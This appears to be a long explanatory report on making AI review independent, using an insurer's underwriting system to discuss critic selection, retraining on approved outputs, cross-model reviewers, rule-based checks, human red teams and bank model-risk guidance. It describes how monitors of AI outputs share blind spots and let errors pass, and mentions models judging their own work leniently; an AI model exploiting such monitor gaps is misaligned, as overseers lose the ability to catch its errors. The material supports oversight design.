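Selection can make the outcome worse in individual cases, which the average doesn't show. For example, 29 drafts for a riverside house might recommend acceptance while 3 recommend referral because there is no flood survey. Critics that learned nothing about the river may dismiss the concern about the missing survey as speculation and score those 3 drafts lower. The review then causes the insurer to discard the only drafts that mention the danger.

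Afrin and Shihab's test on real models is small. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each maths problem, and five automatic judges chose among them. Of the 120 problems in the final test, 44 had at least one right answer among the 32, but choosing by the panel's average score found a right answer for only 12. Panels of five did better than single judges by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overstated quality less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average. Only 3% of the small model's answers were right, so choosing a right one was unusually hard, and the experiment can't show how much of the failure came from shared error.

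Like a faulty answer key, a faulty reference for true quality makes it hard to measure the errors that critics share, because the reference's own mistakes look like shared errors. Afrin and Shihab show that two references can solve this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the critics' errors. They tried two automatic references from different model families, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

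The insurer can run into this problem without generating 32 drafts. It also selects by the critic's score if it tries ten versions of the system's instructions and keeps the one that gets the fewest flags, or if it buys the system that the critic rates highest. The warning sign would be the critic's score rising much more than accuracy on independently checked cases.

### Retraining on what the reviewer approved

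A recommendation affects one application when it is selected, but it can affect all later ones if it becomes a training example. The insurer's reviewer caught 48 of the system's 80 errors and missed 32. If the insurer corrects the 48 and retrains the system on them, the system learns nothing directly about the other 32. If the insurer also uses the approved recommendations, including the 32 errors, as examples of good work, it teaches the system to accept riverside houses.

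Rajput and colleagues describe the starting point using the system's error rate and the share of its errors that the checker accepts. At the insurer, these are 8% and 40%, so 3.2% of all recommendations are both wrong and approved. Their theory predicts that this 3.2% will stay the same through any number of retraining rounds if the corrections teach the system nothing about the errors the checker misses.

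The researchers tested the theory in an artificial setting where they could control the blind spot. A simple model sorted items into ten categories, and the checker approved anything the model did within a fixed region. They trained the model for eight rounds and repeated this 20 times with different random starting points. The checker's own estimate in the table is the share of delivered answers that it rejected on a second reading.

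| Training | Delivered answers that were wrong | The checker's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 4.8% |
| Corrections to rejected answers | 24.9% | 4.6% |
| Corrections plus approved answers | 29.6% | 4.5% |
| Every item, with a perfect checker | 0% | 0% |

Training on approved answers erased more than half of the improvement from corrections alone. The model still did no worse than it would have with no training, although Rajput and colleagues had thought it might. Their prediction of an unchanging floor was also too pessimistic here, because lessons from the visible errors carried over to some of the hidden ones. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work as described, but not how large the effect would be in a language model, because the researchers chose the size of the blind spot and kept it in one place.

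Rajput and colleagues' experiments with real language models don't settle whether a blind spot survives good training. They never trained those models on approved answers, and the training on corrections did harm. In the run whose errors the checker failed to track, up to 32% of delivered answers were wrong, compared with about 13% for an untrained copy of the model. With further rounds, models stopped producing answers in a usable format, probably because the corrections covered the hardest questions and came in another model's style. The rise in errors is therefore evidence of bad training that the checker failed to notice. The researchers also trained each version only once, so the exact path could differ on another attempt.

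If retraining worked as the insurer hoped, the blind spot could be even harder to notice. Suppose it removes 36 of the 48 errors that the reviewer can catch and none of the other 32. The next 1,000 applications would produce 44 wrong recommendations, and the reviewer would flag 12 of them. With the same 10% false alarm rate, it would also flag about 96 sound ones. Total flags would fall from 140 to 108, which is partly real progress. But the catch rate would drop from 60% to 27%, although the reviewer hasn't changed, and only one flag in nine would be correct. Underwriters reading the flags might reasonably conclude that the system no longer needs a reviewer, even though it still approves as many riverside houses as before.

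## Choosing a reviewer that fails differently

To catch the riverside houses, the insurer needs a reviewer that doesn't make the system's mistakes. It could use the same model in a fresh session, a different model, or a model from a different company. It could also bring in new evidence, write a fixed rule or ask a person. Each choice removes only some of what the reviewer has in common with the system.

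### What a reviewer can share with the system

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists six things that two AI roles can have in common. The article is about AI that writes, defends and attacks software, but the list needs little translation:

| What they can share | At the insurer | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned from the same ten dry years | A model or person that learned from other material |
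| Model lineage | Both descend from one base model | A model with a different ancestor |
| Training procedure and supplier | The same ratings and tests shaped both | A different company's model |
| Tools and context | Both read the same conversation or the same summary of the file | A fresh session, other documents, another database |
| Method of checking | Both judge by learned patterns | A calculation, lookup or formal rule |
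| Standard | Both treat ten years without a claim as proof of low risk | Someone with the authority to change the manual |

Buying a reviewer model from another company changes the supplier and perhaps the lineage, but companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the change is smaller than it seems. Ghanem points out that the engineering standard IEEE 1012 defines independent verification by technical, managerial and financial separation. Two organisations could meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

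The list helps locate shared errors but doesn't measure how common they are. Ghanem measures this with the *coincident-failure ratio*, which is the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors unrelated to the system. Suppose the insurer's underwriters put 100 *planted errors* (known mistakes inserted to test the reviewer) into old recommendations, and the reviewer misses 16. It misses 32 of the system's 80 errors, so the ratio is 40% divided by 16%, or 2.5. A ratio of 1 would not indicate a shared weakness.

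A high ratio can also mean that the planted errors were too easy, so the underwriters should make them about as hard to spot as real ones. Ghanem recommends calculating a separate ratio for each type of error. The insurer's reviewer might score close to 1 on contradictory documents and far higher on location errors. The six rows are a sensible checklist of possible causes, but Ghanem ran no experiment to confirm them.

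### A fresh session

Starting a new conversation is the easiest change. It removes the discussion that led to the draft, but the reviewer keeps the same training and standard.

*Cross-Context Review* tested this on 30 items that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude also planted five errors in each item, 150 in total, and then reviewed every item three times under each of four arrangements.

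The study scores reviews by F1, as Qiu and Gill did. The catch rate here is the share of planted errors found:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

The reviewer in the insurer's first table, with a precision of 34% and a catch rate of 60%, would have an F1 of 44%.

A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the same session. On average, the fresh review reported 4.5 problems per item, and 1.4 of them matched a planted error. The second review in the same session reported more problems, 5.5 per item, but only 1.1 matched.

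However, a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the corrected version of the study found no significant advantage for the fresh session over that single review. The earlier version had claimed a significant advantage, which would have remained if the correction had not dropped one run. In that run, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so nobody could confirm that they were the model's own output.

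Even the clearer result is hard to interpret because the fresh sessions mostly reviewed in English and the others in Korean, while the answer key was in Korean. An insurer that wants a second look should still use a new session, since that costs almost nothing. Khullar and colleagues found that models were lenient when they rated work in the same conversation, which is probably a better reason to use a new session than these scores.

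### A different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used the same 30 items and added three reviewers from two other companies to the four existing Claude arrangements. GPT-5.4 was the strongest by its maker's description, Gemini 2.5 Pro came next, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was a cheaper model. Each new reviewer worked both with and without the request that had produced the item. This made ten arrangements and 900 reviews, of which Song excluded 30 for the doubtful run and 14 because the call had failed.

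| Reviewer | What it received | Planted errors found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | Whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second look in same session | Conversation and first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | Request and item | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude, fresh session | Item only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and item | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
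| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Item only | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and item | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Item only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Request and item | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Item only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over a fresh Claude session that saw only the item could easily be due to chance. Only Claude's second look in the same conversation differed significantly from that fresh session. Gemini Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so using a different model did not by itself improve the review.

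The overall scores hide a difference between tutorials and code. On the tutorials, all six arrangements with another company's model scored higher (30.1% to 42.1%) than all four with Claude (17.4% to 24.5%). On code, Claude in a fresh session came first with 40.7%. An insurance file is more like a tutorial than a program, so the tutorial results may matter more to the insurer, but ten tutorials are a small sample and Song did not test the difference for significance.

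Reviewers from other companies also raised some false alarms because of gaps in their own training. By a rough keyword count, these made up 187 of their 1,995 false alarms, and in most of them the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. An outside model might likewise object that the insurer doesn't sell a policy it launched last month. Including the current product list with the file should prevent some of these errors.

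### How much the findings overlap

A reviewer with an ordinary score can still be useful if it finds errors the other reviewer misses. Song measured overlap as the number of planted errors both reviews found, divided by the number at least one found. Two reviews by the same model in the same setup overlapped by 52% to 62%. Fresh Claude sessions overlapped with GPT-5.4 by 46% and with Gemini Flash by 37%.

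Claude's reviews in the original session and in a fresh one overlapped by about 60%, at least as much as two reviews under the same arrangement. Starting a new session barely changed which errors were found, but switching to a different model did change them. Some of the lower overlap with Flash arises simply because Flash found fewer errors that could match Claude's.

Song then compared pairs of reviews, so that every option used two model calls. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64 of the 150 errors. One Claude session and one GPT-5.4 review found 85. The difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0) is unlikely to be due to chance.

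The pair still missed many of the same errors. In the runs that Song compared, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they missed 65. Adding Gemini Pro as a third reviewer raised the total number of errors found only from 85 to 87.

### Different, or just better?

GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as two Claude sessions found together. The mixed pair may have done well because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, not because it differed from Claude. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews is a fairer test. On the 29 items where every review succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points could be chance (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3).

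So Song only partly answers the title question. A second model helped when it was a strong reviewer but offered no advantage when it was a weak one. It is still unclear whether being different added anything beyond that strength. In a check on older public data from another benchmark, the mixed pair gained half a point, which didn't settle the question either.

The 14-point gain is also less certain than its interval suggests. Claude's three runs in fresh sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and Song's main comparison used the run that found 56. A program matched findings to planted errors and could credit a reviewer for pointing at the right line without identifying the mistake. It may also have undercounted Claude's English-language findings, which would exaggerate what GPT-5.4 added.

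*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer warning against choosing a reviewer merely because it is different. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 problems. Each then reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running them, and returned a final program to replace each draft.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT |
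|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired 26 of GPT's 33 failing programs and broke 5 of the 83 that worked. GPT, reviewing the same programs, repaired 21 and broke 6. On Claude's drafts, each model repaired 3 of the 10 failures, but GPT broke 13 working programs and Claude broke 3, so the outside reviewer had no advantage. Ten failures are too few to compare the repairs with confidence. Breaking correct work matters less at an insurer whose critic can only flag a recommendation, though every mistaken objection still takes up an underwriter's time.

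Claude working alone also did slightly better than GPT with Claude as its reviewer, and it cost 23 cents per task instead of 44. An insurer that can afford a stronger model as the reviewer should first consider using that model to make the recommendations.

Rajput and colleagues' checker missed more of a larger model's errors, and *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern on difficult maths. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of its three reviewers, could not identify errors in the stronger models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's answers, so those errors may have been harder to spot, though Gemini may also have been lenient towards itself.

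The best evidence that difference itself helps comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tested a much larger set of models (37, all openly available) on nine kinds of task. It measured *verifier gain*, the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. At the insurer, the reviewer approved 860 recommendations, of which 828 (96.3%) were sound, compared with 92% of all recommendations, so the gain is 4.3 points.

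The gain was smallest when a model checked itself and largest when the checker came from a different family of models. More accurate models were better at improving other families' answers but not their own. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, checkers approved more wrong answers and produced smaller gains when the two models' solutions were more similar. This is only an association, as is Goel and colleagues' similar finding. Lu and colleagues counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families although Alibaba makes both, so models from different families can come from the same company.

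It seems reasonable to start with the strongest reviewers available and choose among them by how much the errors they miss differ from those the present critic misses. The insurer can run each candidate on its 80 known errors and count how many the candidate catches that the present critic missed.

### Evidence from outside the file

Lu and colleagues also found that checking improved answers more on logic and maths tasks than on others. Answers to these tasks can be hard to produce but easy to check, as with a completed sudoku. Checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

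The river's flood risk is a question of fact, and a flood map would give both the reviewer and the underwriter something definite to consult. A general-purpose model from another company might object to a riverside house because its training text mentioned a flood there that was missing from the training data of the insurer's own critic. But the insurer can't count on that, and an underwriter would have trouble verifying the objection.

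*Cross-Context Review* contains an accidental example of the same problem. AI sessions helped draft and review the paper. A reviewer in a fresh session found 15 errors but did not question the reference list. A later session that focused on references found that 7 of the 15 entries had invented co-authors or wrong initials. The earlier reviewer had the whole draft, but nothing in it showed that the names were wrong, as a search in a library catalogue would have.

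New evidence helps only if the reviewer gets it directly, and not through the system's summary.

### When a rule beats another model

Some checks don't need a model. A program can add up a premium, compare the sum insured with the policy limit, or look up an address on a flood map. Ghanem recommends such tools over learned reviewers wherever they exist, because they don't share a language model's tendencies. A lookup doesn't learn from past cases, so ten dry years can't skew its result, and neither can a confident tone.

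A rule is the better choice when someone can state in advance exactly what would make a recommendation wrong, and the rule can use facts from a source that the system didn't write. For example, the insurer could refer any recommendation to accept a house in a mapped flood zone if the file has no flood survey. A model could apply the same instruction, but it might fail to do so when the file is long, or produce a reason to make an exception.

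A rule-based check misses errors that its rule doesn't cover. Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that a check is only as good as its anchor, the source of the standard it applies. One maths problem in Yin's tests had two correct answers, 0 and 2, and the system gave only 2. The checker put 2 into the problem, found that it worked, and passed the answer. It couldn't detect the missing 0 because it tested only what the system had proposed. A check that solved the equation and compared the full set of solutions would have failed the answer.

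The same gap could let the riverside houses pass review. Suppose the system lists fire and theft as the risks, and a rule confirms that it priced both correctly, but flood is missing from the list. To close the gap, the rule should start from a fixed list of risks and require an entry for each one, regardless of which risks the system listed.

Yin tried something similar with a language model's diagnoses of invented patients. A simple rule checked whether each case contained the laboratory results that a confident diagnosis would need. It flagged all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had accepted, and raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but there were only three overconfident diagnoses to catch, and Yin had adjusted the rule before getting this result.

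Yin then replaced the rule with the Alvarado score, an established estimate of appendicitis risk based on eight facts about the patient. When a fact was missing, the program calculated the patient's lowest and highest possible scores. One patient's range was 3 to 8, too wide to support a diagnosis. Another's was 7 to 9, which meant high risk whatever the missing test result was. The insurer could treat a missing flood survey the same way. If the recommendation would be "accept" under both the best and the worst plausible survey, the file can go ahead. If the decisions differ, it goes to an underwriter.

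### What a rule cannot judge

Even a correct rule fails if it gets the wrong input. Yin built a system in which a language model divided maths problems into parts and a program checked each part. The program had passed all 42 of its tests. But on 20 problems, the full system got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while the language model alone got all 20 right every time. The model often divided the problems badly, so the program checked the wrong parts. A flood lookup would fail the same way if the system copied the address incorrectly, so the rule should take the address from the application form.

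Applying a rule also can't show whether the rule's standard is right. A program that applied the manual's ten-year test would pass the riverside houses just as the critic did. Recalculating a premium shows that the arithmetic is correct, but not that the rate was high enough.

Yin goes further and treats another language model's verdict as no better grounded than a model's check of itself, because both can fail in the same way. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checkers in other model families, so Yin's position is too strong as practical advice. It does hold when the manual contains a mistake, because models from any company may apply that mistake in the same way.

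Ghanem concludes that someone with authority over the requirements has to decide what the checks should enforce, answer for the result, and be able to stop the system. This doesn't require a person to approve every case. Nor is a person automatically independent of the AI. Ghanem cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it was secure. This is another reason to have underwriters make some of their judgements blind.

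### The insurer's choice

Suppose the insurer uses flood maps and later claims to identify all 80 errors, and sorts them by what a reviewer would have needed to notice each one:

| Kind of error | Number | Best reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| House in a mapped flood zone, no flood survey | 26 | Rule with a map lookup |
| Wrong sum, exceeded limit, or undeclared claim that is in a shared database | 14 | Rule |
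| Conflict between documents, or a stated fact with no source | 24 | Critic model, preferably from another company |
| Flood risk that the map doesn't show, such as a blocked culvert | 4 | Person with local knowledge |
| Unusual house that the manual doesn't cover or treats wrongly | 12 | Experienced underwriter |

The flood rule comes first because the present critic misses all 30 riverside houses. Suppose the rule flags 45 recommendations, of which 26 are wrong and 19 are sound. Together, the critic and the rule catch 74 of the 80 errors, compared with 48 for the critic alone. False alarms rise from 92 to at most 111.

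The current critic already finds 48 of the 50 errors that don't involve the river, so a second critic with the same blind spot could have caught at most two more. It could also have added about 83 false alarms.

The rules for sums, limits and past claims would catch few new errors, for the same reason. They are still worth having because they give the underwriter a definite answer, and the critic can then be used mainly for reading the documents. Each rule needs a third result, "not checked", for when the map service is down or doesn't list the address. The file then goes to an underwriter, as it does after a failed critic review.

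Catching the 24 conflicts between documents requires a reviewer that can read. No one can write a rule for every way a survey might contradict an application, and a person would take too long to compare all the documents. A model from another company is the natural first candidate, but the insurer should keep its present critic if the new model catches no more of the old errors or raises many more false alarms.

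The 16 errors left for people are harder to route, because no rule can pick out the houses that the manual doesn't cover. The critic flags most of the 12 unusual houses, and an underwriter should decide those herself rather than ask another model. For the blocked culvert, the insurer could have someone who knows the area read a random sample of the approved files. When that person finds an affected house, the insurer can add the culvert to the lookup, and whoever owns the manual has to decide whether ten years without a claim should still count as proof of low risk.

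## Setting up a human red team

Finding 16 of the insurer's 80 errors requires a person. An underwriter with local knowledge might spot all 16 and still change nothing if she has 20 more files to read by lunchtime and reports to the manager who bought the AI. Before asking people to challenge the system, the insurer has to decide what they may look at, how much time they have, and who must respond to them.

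The third edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) covers most of these points. It mainly teaches quick techniques that people can apply to their own work, because the ministry considers formal red teams slow to set up and hard to staff. The ministry still prefers a separate team for complex problems, and its advice on running one needs little change for an insurer.

### A written mandate

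The ministry wants every red team to have a sponsor, who sets the question and the scope and gives the team any authority it needs. The sponsor must also be prepared to act on the findings. It is safer to put these terms in writing, because a manager who dislikes a finding may otherwise reply that nobody asked for it. The insurer's mandate might look like this:

| Term | What the insurer writes down |
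|---|---|
| Question | Would a careful underwriter with the whole file reverse this recommendation, and why? |
| Cases | Houses that the manual doesn't cover, plus a random 20 approved files a month |
| Evidence | The application and attachments, the claims database, flood maps, and the right to order a survey |
| Time | Up to two hours per file, during which the decision letter waits |
| Reporting line | To the chief risk officer, who manages neither the underwriters nor the AI's developers |
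| Answer | The head of underwriting accepts or rejects each objection in writing, with a reason, before the letter goes out |

The wording of the question matters most. If the insurer asks whether the AI followed the manual, the team will approve the riverside houses, because the manual allows them. The question in the table lets the team object to the manual itself.

Instructions for a red team can easily be too vague. Armed Forces Journal's *A better way to use red teams* describes an Arctic Command whose admiral wants a red team to provide independent thinking, improve decisions and increase understanding of adversaries and allies. Those aims are reasonable, and the admiral also told his staff to write a procedure to go with them. An insurer that wrote down only the aims would still not know which files the team reads or who has to reply.

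### Who sits on the team

The ministry recommends a red team of four to eight people, ideally six. Smaller teams start to lack variety. In larger ones, discussion becomes hard to manage and each member contributes less. These are rules of thumb, and the ministry acknowledges there is no right answer.

A human red team needs both experts in the subject and good analytical thinkers who don't know the subject at all. At the insurer, the experts could be a senior underwriter, a flood engineer and someone who handles claims. A colleague from the accounts department could ask why ten quiet years prove anything. The leader needs enough credibility that the head of underwriting can't easily dismiss the findings.

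The ministry prefers a team formed for a single project to a permanent one. That suits a military plan better than an insurer that receives recommendations every day. An insurer could compromise by keeping the team but rotating its members, perhaps every six months. The ministry advises similar rotation for devil's advocates. At the insurer, rotation would also return people to ordinary underwriting before their colleagues came to see them as professional opponents.

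Resentment is a risk. The ministry warns that the people under review may mistrust an outside team, and that an unscrupulous boss may use one selectively for "hatchet jobs". Picking some of the files at random gives a little protection, because no manager chooses whose work the team attacks in those cases.

### Evidence and time

A team with the whole file can carry out the handbook's *assumptions review*. Members write out the case for the recommendation and mark every assumption in it, including those hidden by words such as "typically" or "experience has shown". For each, they ask how confident anyone is in it and on what evidence, whether it could have been true in the past but not this time, when it would fail, and what would follow if it did. They then rate it as supported, caveated or unsupported.

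For a riverside house, the key assumption is that ten years without a claim mean a low risk of flooding, and the evidence is the insurer's own claims record. When the team asks what would make the assumption fail, the flood engineer can answer "a wet year", and someone then has to check how wet the last ten years were. Until they do, the assumption is unsupported, even though every fact in the file is correct.

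In a second technique, the *quality of information check*, the team lists the sources and asks, among other things, whether they are all of the same type. For example, a recommendation might cite 40 neighbouring houses with no flood claims. If all 40 records come from one database and cover the same dry years, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 40.

According to the ministry, the more formal techniques can take several hours. If six people spent two hours together on each of the 1,000 applications, they would use 12,000 hours, roughly a year's work for seven full-time employees. The mandate therefore limits the team to unusual houses and a sample. Within those limits, one member can read each file first and bring only the doubtful ones to the group.

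### What bank supervisors mean by effective challenge

American bank supervisors use the term *effective challenge* for critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. Anyone who looks up the term should check the document's date, because the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. A supplier that still advertises compliance with SR 11-7 is citing withdrawn guidance.

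Under the new text, challengers need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence within the organisation to bring about change. The last condition is the easiest to neglect. A bank can hire a skilled statistician who works independently of the model's developers, but she lacks the required influence if the head of lending can ignore her memos.

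Effective challenge is not a legal requirement, though. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and "agentic" AI, which takes actions by itself. It therefore covers a conventional statistical model that scores loan applications, but not a language model that writes recommendations about them. The agencies leave each bank to work out suitable controls for tools outside the guidance's scope.

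The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it and other agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In the same bulletin, the OCC withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

The guidance is also about models rather than individual decisions. Experts who validate a loan-scoring model check whether its design is sound and whether its predictions match what happened later. A bank could do both well and still have nobody to object when the model wrongly refuses an applicant. An insurer that borrows the idea therefore has to apply it to both the system and a selection of its recommendations.

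The agencies advise banks to assess risk across all their models together, because common assumptions, data or methods could affect several models at once. For the insurer, that means checking the system and its critic together, since each might pass a separate validation on the same ten years of files and still share a blind spot with the other.

### Whom the team reports to

The agencies warn in their guidance about conflicts of interest between reporting lines, but they also hold that the quality of validation depends more on its rigour than on the organisation chart. Both points seem right. A red team that reports to the head of underwriting has an obvious reason to be lenient. Having it report to the chief risk officer instead removes that reason, but doesn't ensure that the team reads the files carefully.

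The British Civil Service's *Skills* (2023) described an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge that gave independent advice directly to the defence secretary. A critic with such access doesn't need the planners' permission to tell the minister what is wrong with a plan. But access alone doesn't oblige anyone to act, as the Israeli office found in 2023.

The written answers required by the insurer's mandate also leave a record that anyone can check. The American guidance mentions documents that track recommendations, responses and exceptions. The insurer could keep a simple log of each objection, the reply, the reason for it and who gave it. If the head of underwriting rejects 19 objections out of 20, either the team is poor or she isn't listening. Later claims and a second look at the disputed files should help show which.

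### Paying someone to disagree

Some members of the team will have to argue against recommendations they think are fine. Psychologists have tested whether such role-play helps, and the results depend on what they compare it with.

Groups usually perform better with organised disagreement than without it. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* summarises more than 20 years of research on devil's advocacy and on dialectical inquiry, which sets a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Both techniques improved groups' performance compared with expert advice that nobody challenged.

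*Uncovering hidden profiles* tested groups on a problem in which members hold different pieces of information and can find the best option only by pooling them. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked. They also had more personal friction, which could make the decision harder to carry out. The benefit may shrink when the important information is more thoroughly scattered, which matters to the insurer because its claims staff, surveyors and underwriters each know something the others don't.

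Sincere disagreement works better still. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) followed up an experiment in which a devil's advocate, whose real opinion was unknown, seemed to make people think up more support for the view they already held. The new study therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose known opinion matched the assigned argument, one whose known opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion remained unknown. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, as measured by the number and quality of the solutions people produced.

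The result for the first kind of advocate is the most awkward one for a paid red team, because that advocate believed the argument and still had less effect than someone who raised it without being told to. Listeners may discount an objection once they know that making it is somebody's job. If so, hiring people who really distrust the AI would solve only part of the problem.

A second experiment, by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, examined which information groups seek. The researchers put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all three members had individually preferred the same option, while in others one member had preferred a different option from the other two. The researchers also had some groups use devil's advocacy. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already favour, and real differences of opinion did more to prevent this than devil's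 advocacy did. The groups' confidence was an important part of the explanation.

None of these experiments measured a catch rate, so the insurer can't use them to estimate how many wrong recommendations a sincere or an assigned critic would find. Nemeth has also claimed, in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), that dissent broadens people's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. That is useful when a group is looking for ideas, but in a review a wrong objection is also a false alarm.

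Still, the results suggest that the team should look for real disagreement first and assign a devil's advocate only when it finds none. Each member reads the file and records a decision, and whoever disagrees with the AI writes the objection. Suppose each of six members has a 30% chance of doubting a particular wrong recommendation. If their doubts are independent, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. If all six learned underwriting from the same manual, that chance could be only slightly above 30%.

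When nobody disagrees, the leader can ask one member to build the best case against the recommendation. The report should label that case as an assigned argument so that the head of underwriting doesn't mistake it for a warning. Members also need permission to report that they found no problems. A manager who rewards the team for the number of its objections will get many, most of them trivial.

A half-hearted review can be worse than no review. The ministry points out that a devil's advocate whom nobody takes seriously can increase confidence in a plan, because the plan appears to have survived a test.

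### How people lose their independence

People can pick up a system's blind spots without having learned from its data. This happens most quickly when they see the system's answer before forming their own, which is why some reviews are blind-first. It can also happen in two other ways, which are harder to notice because they look like good preparation.

The first is to rely on the AI's summary. Suppose six reviewers read the full file, and each independently has a 50% chance of missing a certain kind of error. All six will miss it only 1.6% of the time. Now suppose they read the system's summary instead, and in one file out of five the summary omits the fact that would reveal the error. Nobody can catch the error in those files, so the chance that all six miss it rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁶, or about 21%. Adding more reviewers can't bring it below 20%, which is the same floor that appeared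 with several similar critic models.

A simple remedy is for at least one member to open the original documents in every case, and for the report to name which documents they opened. An AI can still help search a long file, as long as the person checks the passage it finds and doesn't treat an empty search as proof that the file contains nothing relevant.

The second way is to use the same AI to prepare the critique. An underwriter who is short of time might paste in a recommendation and ask the system's own model what could be wrong with it. She gets a fluent list about wiring and roofs, which leaves out the river for the same reason the recommendation did. She agrees with most of it and submits it under her name. If four members of the team do this, the insurer will count four human reviewers when it has one model's opinion four times.

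A ban on using AI would be hard to enforce, and a model from another company may add something useful. The insurer could instead ask members to write down their own objections before they consult any AI, then record which model they used and what it added. After a few months, the insurer could check the log to see whether members who used the system's model tend to raise the same points.

Colleagues can sway a person's judgement, as a machine can. The ministry singles out authority and consensus as pressures on judgement, and suggests that everyone speak once before anyone speaks twice, with the most senior people last. In a six-person team, this takes a few minutes and prevents the senior underwriter from settling the matter before the others have spoken.

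### A thousand targets in a day

All of this assumes a decision can wait for an afternoon. In the war between the United States and Iran that began on 28 February 2026, decisions came much faster. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a figure it credits to the *Washington Post*. Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System.

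A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Ten reviewers working in parallel without rest would have 14.4 minutes for each. Keeping ten reviewers at work around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 30 people. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on the programme that gives a pace of 5,000 targets in a single day. At that pace, the same ten reviewers would have less than three minutes per target.

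These averages don't show how long anyone spent on a target. Planners may have prepared many of the files long before the war, and Central Command may have had far more than ten reviewers. A quarter of an hour can also be enough, since the intensive-care doctors who judged blind typically took far less per patient.

Full red-team exercises couldn't keep up with 1,000 targets a day. If each six-person team needed three hours per target and worked an eight-hour shift, the reviews would take 375 teams, or 2,250 people. *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) reports that a September 2024 search of US Army records found 235 red-team positions across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve.

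Official doctrine favours more red-teaming than those staff numbers could supply. FAS's *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* describes a 2016 Joint Chiefs of Staff publication that recommends having independent experts critique operations during planning. In 2021, the Army stopped funding the school that had taught red-teaming at Fort Leavenworth since 2004 and, according to Oren, spent the $2.5 million on other priorities. War on the Rocks reports that the school had no designated successor, which left the teaching scattered across service schools and online modules. Oren wants trained red teams down to battalion level, but his evidence that they improve operations comes from doctrine, interviews and historical examples, not a controlled comparison.

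### What is known about the AI's role

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. US military investigators have said that American forces probably carried out the strike, but the Pentagon has not released their findings, according to Military Times.

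The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found from satellite images that it had been inside the compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media, so a reviewer might have found evidence online within a few minutes that the building was in use as a school.

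Nobody has established publicly whether AI selected the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon that question on 12 March, naming Maven. The target may have come from an AI's proposal, an old list or a person's mistake. The case shows what an independent check of a target should look for, but it is not evidence that an AI recommended the strike or that a reviewer approved such a recommendation too quickly.

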